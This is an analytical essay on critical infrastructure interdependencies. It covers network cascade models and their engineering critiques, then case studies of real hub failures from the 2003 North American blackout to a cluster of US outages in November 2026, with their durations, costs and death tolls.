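Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted interdependencies into four classes in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. Lewis and Petit write in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* that this scheme is still the most widely used in homeland security.

- **Physical:** each infrastructure needs a material product of the other. A coal-fired power station needs trains to deliver its coal, and the railway needs electricity.
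- **Cyber:** an infrastructure needs information that arrives over a network. A freight railway may be unable to dispatch its wagons if the computers that track them go down.
- **Geographic:** infrastructures sit close enough together for one local event to damage them all. A flood in a single street can put a gas main and a telephone exchange out of action, although neither needs the other.
- **Logical:** one infrastructure affects another in some remaining way, usually through people's decisions. The authors' example, which Penn State World Campus quotes in its teaching material, is cheap petrol that tempts holidaymakers onto the roads and causes traffic jams.

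Coordination hubs are connected to other systems mainly by cyber and logical dependencies. When a payment system stops, a shop's card terminal fails because of a cyber dependency. If a wholesaler then refuses to deliver to the shop, that dependency is logical, because the wholesaler is physically able to deliver but decides not to.

Logical links are also the least understood. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complained that their colleagues treated these links as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely included them in assessments. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, still found little work on how to apply the idea or quantify it. The models in the rest of this section mostly leave out the human decisions involved, which limits what they can show about a society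 that has lost its payments or communications.

### Three kinds of failure

Peerenboom also helped to classify failures, with Gillette, Fisher and colleagues, in *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*. Their types include cascading failures, such as a power cut that stops the water pumps, and common-cause failures, such as a storm that brings down both power lines and telephone masts.

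In an escalating failure, two infrastructures fail independently, but one failure makes the other worse. For example, a water main bursts, and the repair takes days longer because a landslide has closed the road the crew would have used. Escalation matters most for the argument about lasting collapse, because it delays repairs.

Gillette and colleagues also distinguish tight links from loose ones. An electric pump is tightly linked to its power supply because it stops as soon as the power does. A short interruption to chlorine deliveries barely affects a treatment works with a large stock, so that link is loose. They thought that deregulation and mergers had tightened many links by removing spare capacity that had cost money but absorbed shocks.

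### Networks with a few highly connected nodes

Physicists leave nearly all of this detail out of their models. They represent a network as a set of nodes joined by links, and they count a node as working as long as it can reach most of the others.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about four. In the other, a few nodes had many links and most had only a few, a pattern physicists call scale-free. They then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps on the shortest route between the remaining nodes.

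Randomly removing 5 per cent of the nodes did not lengthen routes through the scale-free network, but it did lengthen those through the random network. Removing the most connected 5 per cent doubled the average route length in the scale-free network.

Both results follow from how links are distributed among nodes. Most nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so random failures mostly hit nodes that few routes pass through. Removing the few highly connected nodes lengthens or cuts routes throughout the network. In the random network, no node matters much more than any other, so it makes little difference which ones fail.

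This is probably the simplest formal version of the idea that a few nodes can matter enormously, but it does not establish the claim about hubs. A message that takes twice as many steps usually still arrives, so longer routes do not necessarily mean a lost service. The number of links a node has also does not show which functions rely on it.

### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied how failures spread when a second network is added. In their model, every node in network A has a partner in network B, and if either partner fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it is disconnected from the largest connected cluster in its own network. The researchers removed some nodes at random and tracked the failures that followed.

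The calculation is easiest to follow with one network first. Suppose its links fall at random. Then

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))

where k is the average number of links per node, p is the fraction of nodes that survive the initial loss, and P is the fraction of all the original nodes that end up in the working cluster. A typical node has kP links into that cluster, and the chance that it happens to have none is exp(−kP), the exponential function of −kP. The bracket is therefore the chance that it has at least one. To end up working, a node must survive the initial loss and have such a link, so the formula multiplies the two chances. P appears on both sides because each node's survival depends on its neighbours', and the solution is the value at which the two sides agree.

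For two fully dependent networks with the same k, the equation becomes

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

The only change is the square, which appears because a node now needs a link to the working cluster in its own network and its partner needs one in the other network.

With an average of four links per node, the two equations give these results:

| Nodes surviving the initial loss | Still working, single network | Still working, dependent pair |
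|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The connected part of the single network shrinks steadily and is almost gone by the time only a quarter of the nodes survive. (Albert and colleagues reported that a random network with the same average number of links fell apart after losing only 28 per cent of its nodes, whereas the formula gives 75 per cent.) The dependent pair holds up fairly well at first. But when about 61.4 per cent of the nodes survive the initial removal, its connected part drops from 31 per cent of the nodes to none. A single network would still have 54 per cent connected at that point.

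### Why the slope becomes a cliff

Suppose that 61 per cent of nodes survive the initial loss, slightly too few for the networks to hold together. Some of the survivors in A are cut off from the rest, which leaves 54 per cent working. The failed nodes' partners in B then fail, which breaks up B and leaves 45 per cent of its nodes working. The damage passes back to A, and the share of working nodes keeps falling, to 41 per cent, then 39, 37 and 36.

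The losses shrink each round at first, falling to less than half a percentage point around the fifteenth. But they never stop, and as the cluster thins out, each further loss cuts off more nodes, so the decline speeds up again. The share is down to 19 per cent by the twenty-eighth round, and two rounds later almost nothing is left. With 62 per cent surviving at the start, the same process slows down and stops at 37 per cent.

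*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review that Buldyrev co-wrote, suggests that a small effort during the slow middle stage could halt the whole cascade. But the people in charge would have to recognise this stage, which looks very much like a recovery.

The equations also show why the pair cannot shrink gradually to a very small working cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 10 per cent of all nodes, and 61 per cent of nodes again survive the initial loss. In a single network, about 20 per cent of nodes would survive and have a link to the cluster, so it would grow. In the dependent pair, only about 7 per cent would survive and have links to the cluster in both networks, so it would shrink, and it would shrink faster as it got smaller. The pair can therefore keep only a large working cluster or none, while a single network can keep a very small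 one.

Adding more networks reduces the initial loss needed to cause a collapse. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, replaced the square with a power of n for n networks and found that the collapse is abrupt whenever n is at least two. With four links per node, their formulas predict a collapse at an initial loss of about 23 per cent for three networks, compared with 39 per cent for two.

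Albert found that a single scale-free network withstands random losses better than a random network does. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that the opposite holds for pairs of networks that depend on each other. A highly connected node in one scale-free network may have a partner with only one link in the other, and if that link is lost, both nodes fail.

Even taken at face value, the model describes random losses rather than the failure of a few hubs. The pair of networks in the example collapses only after losing nearly two-fifths of its nodes, and losing that much of a country's infrastructure would already be a disaster. A small extra loss causes collapse only if the system is already near that threshold, and the model gives no reason to think that any real system is.

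### Do connection maps predict real failures?

Buldyrev and Havlin, two of the model's inventors, wrote in a review with Valdez and colleagues that it "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system, which the original paper had used only as an illustration. The model does not fit because it assumes that every node cut off from the largest cluster fails, whereas part of a real grid can keep running by itself if it contains enough power stations. Operators sometimes split a grid deliberately to stop a cascade. When other researchers let clusters above a modest size keep working in the model, the collapse became gradual.

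Another objection is that many models that use only a map of connections misrepresent how electricity moves. They assume that a failed node passes its load to its neighbours. When a power line fails in a real grid, the current spreads over every other available path, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They used a standard test network and data on 40 sections of a large grid, with the locations removed. For each simulated disturbance, they calculated measures from the map alone, including connectivity loss (the average share of generators that a node could no longer reach). They also ran a model of power flow, in which overloaded lines disconnected one after another, and recorded the size of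 the resulting blackout.

The maps and the power-flow model showed similar trends when averaged over many simulations, but they matched poorly for individual disturbances. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was about 0.48, so the map accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many disturbances that cut off fewer than 10 per cent of generators still caused very large blackouts. A map may therefore make a grid look either safer or more fragile than it is.

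In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues went further and reversed the main conclusion. They paired a model grid of 2,383 nodes with a communication network and varied the share of nodes with a link between the two. For each setting, they ran a thousand trials in which a random 5 per cent of the nodes failed. Under Buldyrev's rules, every additional link between the networks did harm.

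The result depended on what the links did. In Korkali's more realistic versions, a control centre used the communication network to see which lines had overloaded and to reduce supply or demand before they failed. The more nodes it could reach, the better the grid survived. This was true both when the communication equipment had reliable batteries and when it could lose power, with a probability equal to the share of local demand that the grid had stopped serving. Links did harm only in an extreme version, where a node's electrical equipment shut down the instant its communications failed. Korkali and colleagues regard that version as unrealistic, because designers try hard to prevent such shutdowns.

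Their paper is a strong objection to the cliff, but it also supports the claim about hubs, because all the benefit came through the control centre, which is a coordination hub. With no links to the centre, the grid behaved exactly like an uncontrolled one, and in a separate comparison the uncontrolled grid proved much more vulnerable than it appeared in a simple map-based model. Linking a grid to a hub made it safer, but the grid would lose that protection if the hub stopped. All the initial failures in the simulations were random, so the results don't show what would happen if a centre issued harmful instructions.

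Small modelling choices can also determine whether a simulated network collapses abruptly. Valdez and colleagues compare grid models that disconnect one overloaded line at a time with models that disconnect all overloaded lines at once. The first method produces blackouts of every size, with large ones rarer than small ones, which roughly matches the historical record. The second produces small blackouts and enormous ones, with few in between.

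Researchers still use connection maps partly because they are easier to build and run than physical models. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) explains that maps need very little data, whereas the most accurate physical models require so much computing that they are often impractical for large systems and many scenarios. Maps also get some broad comparisons right. When Korkali and colleagues tested five network shapes, the map-based and physical models gave nearly the same ranking by strength.

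The physicists reply that they never meant to predict the behaviour of particular systems. Valdez and colleagues say that simple models show which mechanisms are possible, and that a model with enough engineering detail to make predictions would have too many parameters for anyone to see why it behaved as it did. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that the cliff is not evidence that a real country is near one. The engineers have the stronger argument on whether connection maps alone can predict how a particular grid will fail.

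### Partial dependence

Some of the most effective qualifications to the model came from its inventors. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) pointed out that in practice not every node in one network depends on the other. A telephone exchange with its own generator, for example, can run for a while without the grid. They varied the share of dependent nodes and found that when it was low enough, the networks broke down gradually as nodes were removed, rather than collapsing suddenly.

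How much dependence must fall to remove the cliff varies with both networks. If every node in B needs A and the two have the same average number of links, the cliff disappears only when fewer than about 21 per cent of the nodes in A need B. A few generators may therefore not be enough to remove it, although Gao and colleagues note that partly dependent networks are always sturdier than fully dependent ones. Later researchers modelled nodes with several possible suppliers, or with suppliers that could each meet part of the need. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025) lists many such variations.

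In the models so far, a link can join any two nodes, however far apart. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) instead placed the nodes on square grids and linked them only to their nearest neighbours, with partners at random positions. Any dependence between the grids, however slight, then produced an abrupt collapse.

How suddenly the network collapses also depends on how far apart partners can be. Valdez and colleagues report that the collapse is gradual when the limit is about eight grid steps or less, and abrupt when it is larger. A water pump usually gets its electricity from somewhere nearby, but the firms that rent computing from a cloud company may be on another continent. If these results carry over to real systems at all, they are more worrying for cloud services than for waterworks.

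The same review describes how, in some of these networks, localized damage, such as an earthquake might cause, dies out if it covers a small area but spreads through the entire system if it covers a larger one. The critical area does not grow with the network, so in a very large network it is a tiny fraction of the whole. This is the closest result in this literature to a small loss that brings down everything. It occurs only for certain combinations of link density and distance between partners, and it depends on the rule that nodes outside the largest cluster stop working. It shows that the idea behind the claim about hubs is coherent, but not that any real infrastructure is vulnerable in this way.

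### Backup supplies and repair

In Buldyrev's model, a node fails the moment its partner does. A waterworks with three weeks of chlorine, however, can run for three weeks without deliveries, so how much a country's networks depend on each other may change during an outage. Batteries and stocks may keep the networks nearly independent for the first hours, but a week later they may be close to the fully dependent pair in the table. Gillette and colleagues make the related point that a two-day outage may be more or less than twice as harmful as a one-day outage.

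Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, where Gillette and colleagues worked, built a program that estimates how likely a service is to return by a given hour. It simulates the repair many times, allowing for failures elsewhere that slow the work. A water company might learn from it that customers would notice nothing for the first four hours and that crews would almost certainly finish the repair in that time. The company may then need no further protection. The program cannot show whether a society would collapse. For a company deciding whether to buy a generator, though, it is much more useful than a percolation threshold, the physicists' term for the point at which a network breaks into disconnected pieces.

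Valdez and colleagues review several models in which repair can stop a cascade. In one, workers restore some failed nodes with more capacity than they had before, and when they start affects how much of the network survives. In others, new links form between the surviving neighbours of failed nodes.

In another model from the review, nodes fail when too few of their neighbours are working and recover after a set time. Under the same conditions, the network can be either mostly working or mostly failed, depending on its previous state, a dependence physicists call hysteresis. Once most of the network has failed, it may stay that way even after conditions return to a level at which it used to work, because each repaired node is surrounded by failed ones and fails again. Of all the mechanisms in these models, this one comes nearest to explaining a lasting collapse. Real engineers have an advantage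 over the model's repair process, however, because they can choose what to repair first and build outwards from a part of the network that works.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that a moderate number of connections between networks limited the largest cascades but made small ones more common. Complete isolation was best at preventing small cascades. A company that judges itself by how often its customers lose service might therefore prefer to isolate its network, even though this makes a rare disaster more likely.

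### Experiments and simulations from 2025 and 2026

*Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, describes experiments in which coupled layers of superconducting material collapsed abruptly, as the theory had predicted. A superconductor carries current without resistance as long as it stays cold. When a spot in one layer warms up and loses that property, it gives off heat, which can make the other layer fail too, and the heat from that failure passes back to the first.

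Physicists have since extended this work. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (2026) examines the role of distance in the same kind of material, and *Interdependent-Network Criticality without a Second Network* (2026) examines a cascading collapse inside a single material, vanadium dioxide. These experiments confirm the theory for systems that meet its assumptions, but they are no evidence that power grids or payment systems meet them. In the experiments, heat spreads through a film with no operator to redirect it and no battery to delay it.

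*Cascading Failure Propagation and Perfect Storms in Interdependent Infrastructures*, a 2025 simulation study, is more informative. It built linked artificial power and water networks for a city and used engineering software to calculate how electricity and water would flow after each failure, unlike the physicists' models. The researchers ran 120,000 simulations, each starting with transmission line failures.

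In 89 per cent of the runs, the failed lines caused no outages at substations or in the water system. Power failures led to a loss of water in only about 4 per cent of runs, but nearly all of those, about 3.7 per cent of the total, ended in large cascades across both networks. That looks a little like the cliff, even in a model with realistic physics.

These percentages describe what happened after the researchers imposed an initial failure, so they are not the chance of such a disaster in any given year. Estimating that chance would require records of actual blackouts to show how often such failures occur, and estimating the expected cost would also require an economic model. The study also covers only power and water systems, which are physically linked. Payments and cloud services would be harder to simulate this way because much of the outcome would depend on people's decisions.

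## What accidental failures of hubs have done

The network models mostly leave out what people do when a service stops, but accidental failures of hubs reveal it. Each failure is a natural experiment that shows how far the trouble spread, who died, what people used instead and how quickly engineers restored the service.

### Eastern North America, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. A joint US–Canadian task force traced it to Ohio in its final report, published in 2004. Shortly after 2.14 p.m., the alarm software in one electricity company's control room stopped working, and the operators didn't notice. By 3.45 p.m. three major lines had sagged into trees and disconnected. The uncontrolled cascade began just before 4.06 p.m. and took about seven minutes.

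The task force concluded that operators could have averted the cascade by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. The cascade cut off 61,800 megawatts, roughly forty times as much. Untrimmed trees and poor planning contributed, but nobody made the smaller cut because operators had lost information about the grid. This is good evidence for the claim about coordination hubs, and it agrees with Korkali and colleagues' simulations, in which a grid survived better when a control centre could monitor it.

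New York City had all its power back after about 29 hours. In some other parts of the United States, power took up to four days to return, and Ontario rationed electricity for more than a week. Cleveland's water pumps stopped. The task force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City, meaning deaths beyond the number expected on those dates given the weather, the season and longer trends. Accidental deaths more than doubled. Deaths from disease rose by only 25 per cent (plausible range 12 to 41 per cent), but they made up most of the excess because disease kills far more people than accidents do on an ordinary day.

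Reports at the time attributed about six deaths in New York to the blackout. Official counts tend to be too low because a doctor who certifies a death from heart failure has little reason to write "blackout" on the form. If the excess death rate had been the same across the whole blackout area as in New York, the blackout would have caused about 550 excess deaths. That is a crude guess, since unusually many New Yorkers live in tall buildings, where lifts and water pumps stop when the power fails.

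### Texas, February 2021

Hundreds of people died in Texas even though the hub worked. During a week of extreme cold, power stations froze or ran out of gas just as demand for heating rose. Controllers at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. According to the final report by federal regulators, this was the largest controlled power cut in US history. If the controllers had taken about four and a half minutes longer to stabilise the grid, many more power stations would have disconnected, and the whole grid might have gone down.

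According to the regulators, more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. In a University of Houston survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they had lost power at some point, for an average of 42 hours, which suggests that the total was far higher. The power cuts also stopped some equipment that supplied gas to power stations, because its owners had not registered it as essential. The electricity and gas failures therefore made each other worse, much as the theory of interdependence predicts.

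The state health department counted 246 deaths, 161 of them from exposure to the cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 excess deaths (range 426 to 978). These figures include some deaths that the storm would have caused even with the power on, such as those on icy roads. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion in economic losses.

The Texas power shortage is mainly evidence about what happens to people in cold houses. It is weak evidence about failures of coordination, because coordination kept the shortage from becoming total.

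### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity, which affected more than 50 million people. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the voltage had risen too high. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further and made more of them disconnect.

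Engineers restored Portugal's transmission grid in about 12 hours and Spain's in about 16. They began with power stations, mostly hydroelectric, that can start without outside electricity, and Spain also drew power from France and Morocco. Spain's main employers' federation estimated the national cost at €1.6 billion, or roughly €35 per person.

Hospitals ran on generators, shops took cash and people listened to battery-powered radios. Telephone masts had batteries too, but many lasted only a few hours, and most of the communications that were still working when the blackout began at lunchtime had failed by the evening. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw traffic from Portugal fall by about half immediately and by about 90 per cent within five hours.

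Press reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, including those of a family poisoned by generator fumes and a woman whose breathing equipment lost power. If New York is a guide, the true number is probably higher.

### The Bank of England, October 2014

Banks in Britain settle their largest payments with one another through a system at the Bank of England. On 20 October 2014 it was down for about nine hours, starting at 6 a.m. Deloitte's review for the Bank found that earlier upgrades had introduced faults that stayed hidden until a routine change the weekend before the outage. Switching to the standby site would not have helped because it ran the same software, which left both sites exposed to the same faults (a common-cause failure).

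Some people buying houses that day had to wait for their money. The Bank kept the system open until 8 p.m. and settled about 143,000 payments, worth £289 billion. Nobody published a figure for the wider cost or reported any deaths.

The Bank's solution worked because a payment made at 6 p.m. is usually as good as one made at noon, whereas electricity has to arrive when people need it. A payment outage therefore does little harm at first and much more once wages, rent and suppliers' bills fall due. The nine-hour outage was too short to show how a country would cope with one that lasted a week.

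### One supplier, many customers

On 19 July 2024 the security software company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair most of the crashed machines individually. About 97 per cent were working again within six days. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct loss to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

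The update crashed under 1 per cent of computers running Windows, but these included machines at hospitals, airlines and emergency call centres. Most airlines recovered in a day or two. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-tracking system could not catch up with the changes. The airline had aircraft and pilots but did not know where each pilot was. There are no confirmed deaths from the update.

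The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 shows what can happen when a cloud control plane fails. According to Amazon, two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database service in one of its regions. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual computers had fallen so far behind that it needed most of the day to catch up. Computers that were already running mostly kept working, but customers struggled to start new ones. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

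Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports about services from banking apps to games. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Customers who kept working copies of their systems in another Amazon region could switch to them, and most others waited.

A failure at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers in July 2022 comes closest to the loop in which an outage hinders its own repair. More than 12 million customers lost mobile and internet service for about 26 hours, and debit card payments failed across the country. Rogers' engineers relied on the company's own network to talk to one another and control its equipment. A review for Canada's telecommunications regulator found that this slowed the repair considerably. Staff used rival companies' networks until they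 restored their own, but they could not have done so if those networks had failed too.

### November 2026

Four hubs failed in the United States between 12 and 17 November 2026. The first was Microsoft 365, which provides email, documents and online meetings. It has more than 430 million users worldwide (Pavithran, *First emails, then flights and banks*, 2026), but nobody has said how many lost service. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (365Fanatic, 2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report, says most users of the email service could not reach their mailboxes. Messages arrived late but were not lost.

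Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the disruption to a hidden defect in the Windows software on its gateway servers, which connect users to their mailboxes. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: engineers had taken some servers out of service for maintenance, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the same gateways, and North American users were at their busiest. Without the defect, these conditions together would not have disrupted service.

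According to the company's preliminary review, reported in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), nearly 14 per cent of capacity was missing. If traffic had been spread evenly, each remaining server would have carried about 16 per cent more than usual. As servers stopped responding, the service sent their traffic to the others, causing an overload cascade within the company's network. At the worst point more than 80 per cent of servers were unresponsive, so the rest would each have faced about five times their normal load.

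On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, a communications failure affected 17 of the 22 centres that control long-distance air traffic over the United States. The government stopped all departures for four to five hours, the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that a contractor's technician had been installing a router, a device that directs network traffic, after a first attempt had failed. A flood of messages then overloaded older equipment. Mitchell (2026) reports in *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* that the agency knew at the time only that the system was overloaded and that a complete failure would endanger lives.

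L3Harris, the contractor, blames the failure on two types of router that could not work together, but the router's manufacturer says its device worked as the installer had set it up. The FAA reported 12,462 cancelled flights. According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, the agency cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. The tracking company FlightAware counted about 9,200. Some travellers were stranded for days.

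Controllers could still guide aircraft already in the air because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. The government stopped departures, accepting a large and expensive disruption to avoid a small chance of a collision. Hub failures kill so few people partly because operators shut down dangerous systems before they become unsafe.

On Monday 16 November, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, delayed payments. Customers of other banks noticed delays too, but only when paying or being paid by a Chase customer (Veiga, 2026, *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*). Zelle, the payment network many of them were using, was fully operational. Chase said customers could still access their accounts, and processing was back to normal that evening.

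The next day, service was also disrupted on NSANet, a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The NSA did not name the network but said that scheduled maintenance had temporarily degraded some internal systems while its most important capabilities kept working. CNN described NSANet as down, while The Record reported intermittent service, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Reports Internal Systems Degraded During Scheduled Maintenance* (2026). The agency staggered its employees' arrival times and did not confirm when it had fully restored service.

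As far as the published times show, no two of the four failures happened at once, although newspapers presented them as a wave. Microsoft's failure ended at 11.10 a.m. Eastern time on the Friday, more than four hours before the air traffic centres had trouble. Air travel was close to normal by Monday, and Chase had recovered before the news about the NSA. The country therefore never had to manage without email, flights and its largest bank's payments at the same time.

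### Were hurried repairs to blame?

Officials said they had found no sign of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" that hostile actors were involved (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Microsoft said it had no indication that AI agents had caused its outage.

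A different explanation involving AI soon appeared, which was that hurried security repairs, known as patches, had overwhelmed the systems. AI models had become very good at finding security flaws, so companies and agencies were rushing to install patches before attackers could exploit the flaws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, traces this explanation to three unnamed people who told the Washington Sun what bank executives and the NSA had said privately to members of Congress. Senator Mark Warner made a similar argument publicly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more cautiously that many organisations were upgrading old systems at about the same time.

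The number of software fixes had risen. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches often skip part of the usual testing and change components that everything else relies on. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) includes his comments but also says that the causes of the outages remained unclear.

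The explanation fits some of the four failures better than others:

- **Air traffic:** it fits badly. The contractor was replacing old telecommunications equipment as part of a long programme of modernisation.
- **Microsoft:** it fits only loosely. The company had begun installing a software fix on the gateways in July, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that it caused no trouble for more than three months. Haste in July could have left a defect in the fix, but emergency repairs that week did not overwhelm the system.
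- **Chase:** it could be right. The bank said only that there was a bug, and did not say how the bug got there.
- **NSA:** it could be right here too, since maintenance often includes installing patches, though "scheduled" and "routine" are odd words for an emergency.

Hurried repairs therefore explain at most two of the four failures, unless new evidence emerges. The officials' statement that the failures were unrelated could still be true, because pressure to repair everything quickly could make separate failures more common without one causing another. If so, AI is already making hubs less reliable without attacking or operating them, although leaving the flaws unrepaired would be dangerous.

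Coincidence is also a reasonable explanation. If failures of this size happened at random about once a month, the chance of four within six days at some point in a given year would be roughly 1 per cent. At two a month, it would be more than 10 per cent. Journalists also look harder for outages when several have just happened. An internal network problem at the NSA, or the brief delay to United Airlines flights on the Monday, might have received little coverage at another time.

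### The cases compared

"None reported" in the table means nobody has publicly attributed a death to the failure. Only the figures for the 2003 blackout and the Texas freeze come from studies of excess deaths.

| Failure | Function lost | People affected | Duration | Cost | Deaths | What substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Electricity | About 50 million | 29 hours in New York; up to 4 days elsewhere | $4–10 billion (US) | About 90 excess deaths in New York City | Generators, rationing |
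| Bank of England, 2014 | Settlement of large payments | No count; about 143,000 payments | About 9 hours | No estimate | None reported | Longer opening hours |
| Texas, 2021 | Electricity | Over 4.5 million | Up to 4 days | $80–130 billion | 246 officially; about 700 excess deaths | Very little |
| Rogers, 2022 | Telephone, internet, debit cards | Over 12 million | About 26 hours | C$150 million in customer credits, plus other losses | No official count | Rival networks, cash |
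| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | No count | Mostly under 6 days | $5.4 billion (large US firms) | None confirmed | Paper, manual work |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Electricity | Over 50 million | 12–16 hours | €1.6 billion (Spain) | About 8 reported | Generators, cash, radios |
| Amazon, 2025 | Cloud services | No count; 17 million reports | 14.5 hours | $38–581 million insured | None reported | Other regions |
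| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Email, meetings | No count | 23 hours 50 minutes | No estimate | None reported | Email queued for later delivery |
| US air traffic, 2026 | Departures | 12,462 cancelled flights, not all due to the stop | 4–5 hours, then days of delays | No estimate | None reported | Surviving radio and radar |
| Chase, 2026 | Prompt payments | Thousands reported problems | Under a day | No estimate | None reported | Later processing |
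| NSA, 2026 | Internal classified network | Agency staff | Not published | No estimate | None reported | Backup systems, staggered arrivals |

A single fault often disrupted services over a very large area. One company's software update crashed computers around the world, and a router installation stopped flights across the United States. Engineers restored nearly all the services within hours or days, and only the blackouts are known to have killed substantial numbers of people.

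Most of these failures disrupted the lives of millions but killed few people or none, so death tolls are a poor measure of them. That supports part of the claim about hubs, but the failures are also evidence against the idea that losing a hub readily leads to lasting collapse.

### Why some outages kill

People who depend on medical equipment at home are usually the first in danger. In the United States, about three million people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, rely on electrical devices such as ventilators and oxygen concentrators. Many of these devices have batteries that last only a few hours. Prezant and colleagues studied New York's health services during the 2003 blackout and found that emergency medical calls rose by more than half and that, among device failures, those of breathing equipment were the heaviest burden. Patients who would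 normally have been safe at home needed hospital beds because hospitals had generators.

Other supplies run out later, so the number of people in danger grows with the length of the outage. Most dialysis clinics, for example, treat half their patients on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and the other half on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. Half the patients miss a session if a clinic closes for one of those days, and all of them do if it closes for two in a row. Some may soon be seriously ill. Medicines that need refrigeration spoil, water tanks empty and hospital generators use up their fuel. US hospitals must plan how they would manage for 96 hours without outside help, and few of the outages in the table lasted that long.

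Cold also endangers healthy people. A house loses heat gradually, so a two-hour power cut in winter is uncomfortable, but a two-day one can cause hypothermia. People who run a generator or burn charcoal indoors to keep warm may die from carbon monoxide poisoning, to which Texas officials attributed 19 of the 246 deaths. Power cuts in hot weather are dangerous too, because fans and air conditioning stop.

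These effects explain why an hour without electricity can be much more dangerous on the fourth day of an outage than on the first. They also explain why the failure of email or a payment system kills so few people within a day, since nobody needs either to breathe or keep warm. A long payment failure could still kill people if it stopped deliveries of fuel, food or medicine, but none of these failures lasted long enough to test that.

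Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria is the best evidence about a much longer outage. The storm hit in September 2017, cutting off electricity to the whole island of about 3.3 million people and knocking out about 95 per cent of its mobile phone sites. A Harvard survey found that households went without electricity for an average of 84 days up to the end of the year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018.

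That is about 900 deaths per million people, roughly 80 times the rate in New York in 2003. The storm also destroyed homes and blocked roads, so the outage did not cause all of these deaths. But in the Harvard survey, people attributed about a third of the deaths in their households after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. The death toll of a hub failure may therefore depend more on how long it lasts than on how many people it affects.

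### What accidents leave untested

Nobody was trying to stop the repairs in these accidents. CrowdStrike had to withdraw its update only once, whereas bombers kept returning to Germany's synthetic fuel plants in 1944. Recovery times from accidents are therefore best read as a lower limit for similar failures caused by a determined attacker.

Diagnosis is also easier after an accident than after an attack, because everyone involved wants the system to work and no one is falsifying the evidence. It can still be slow. L3Harris published its explanation of the air traffic failure 17 days after it happened, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, complained that the contractor had taken too long to find the source. An attacker who hid the cause could prolong diagnosis, but a network can recover before diagnosis is complete. Hanson reports that the air traffic network stabilised once L3Harris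 had blocked two suspect sites, long before anyone could fully explain the fault.

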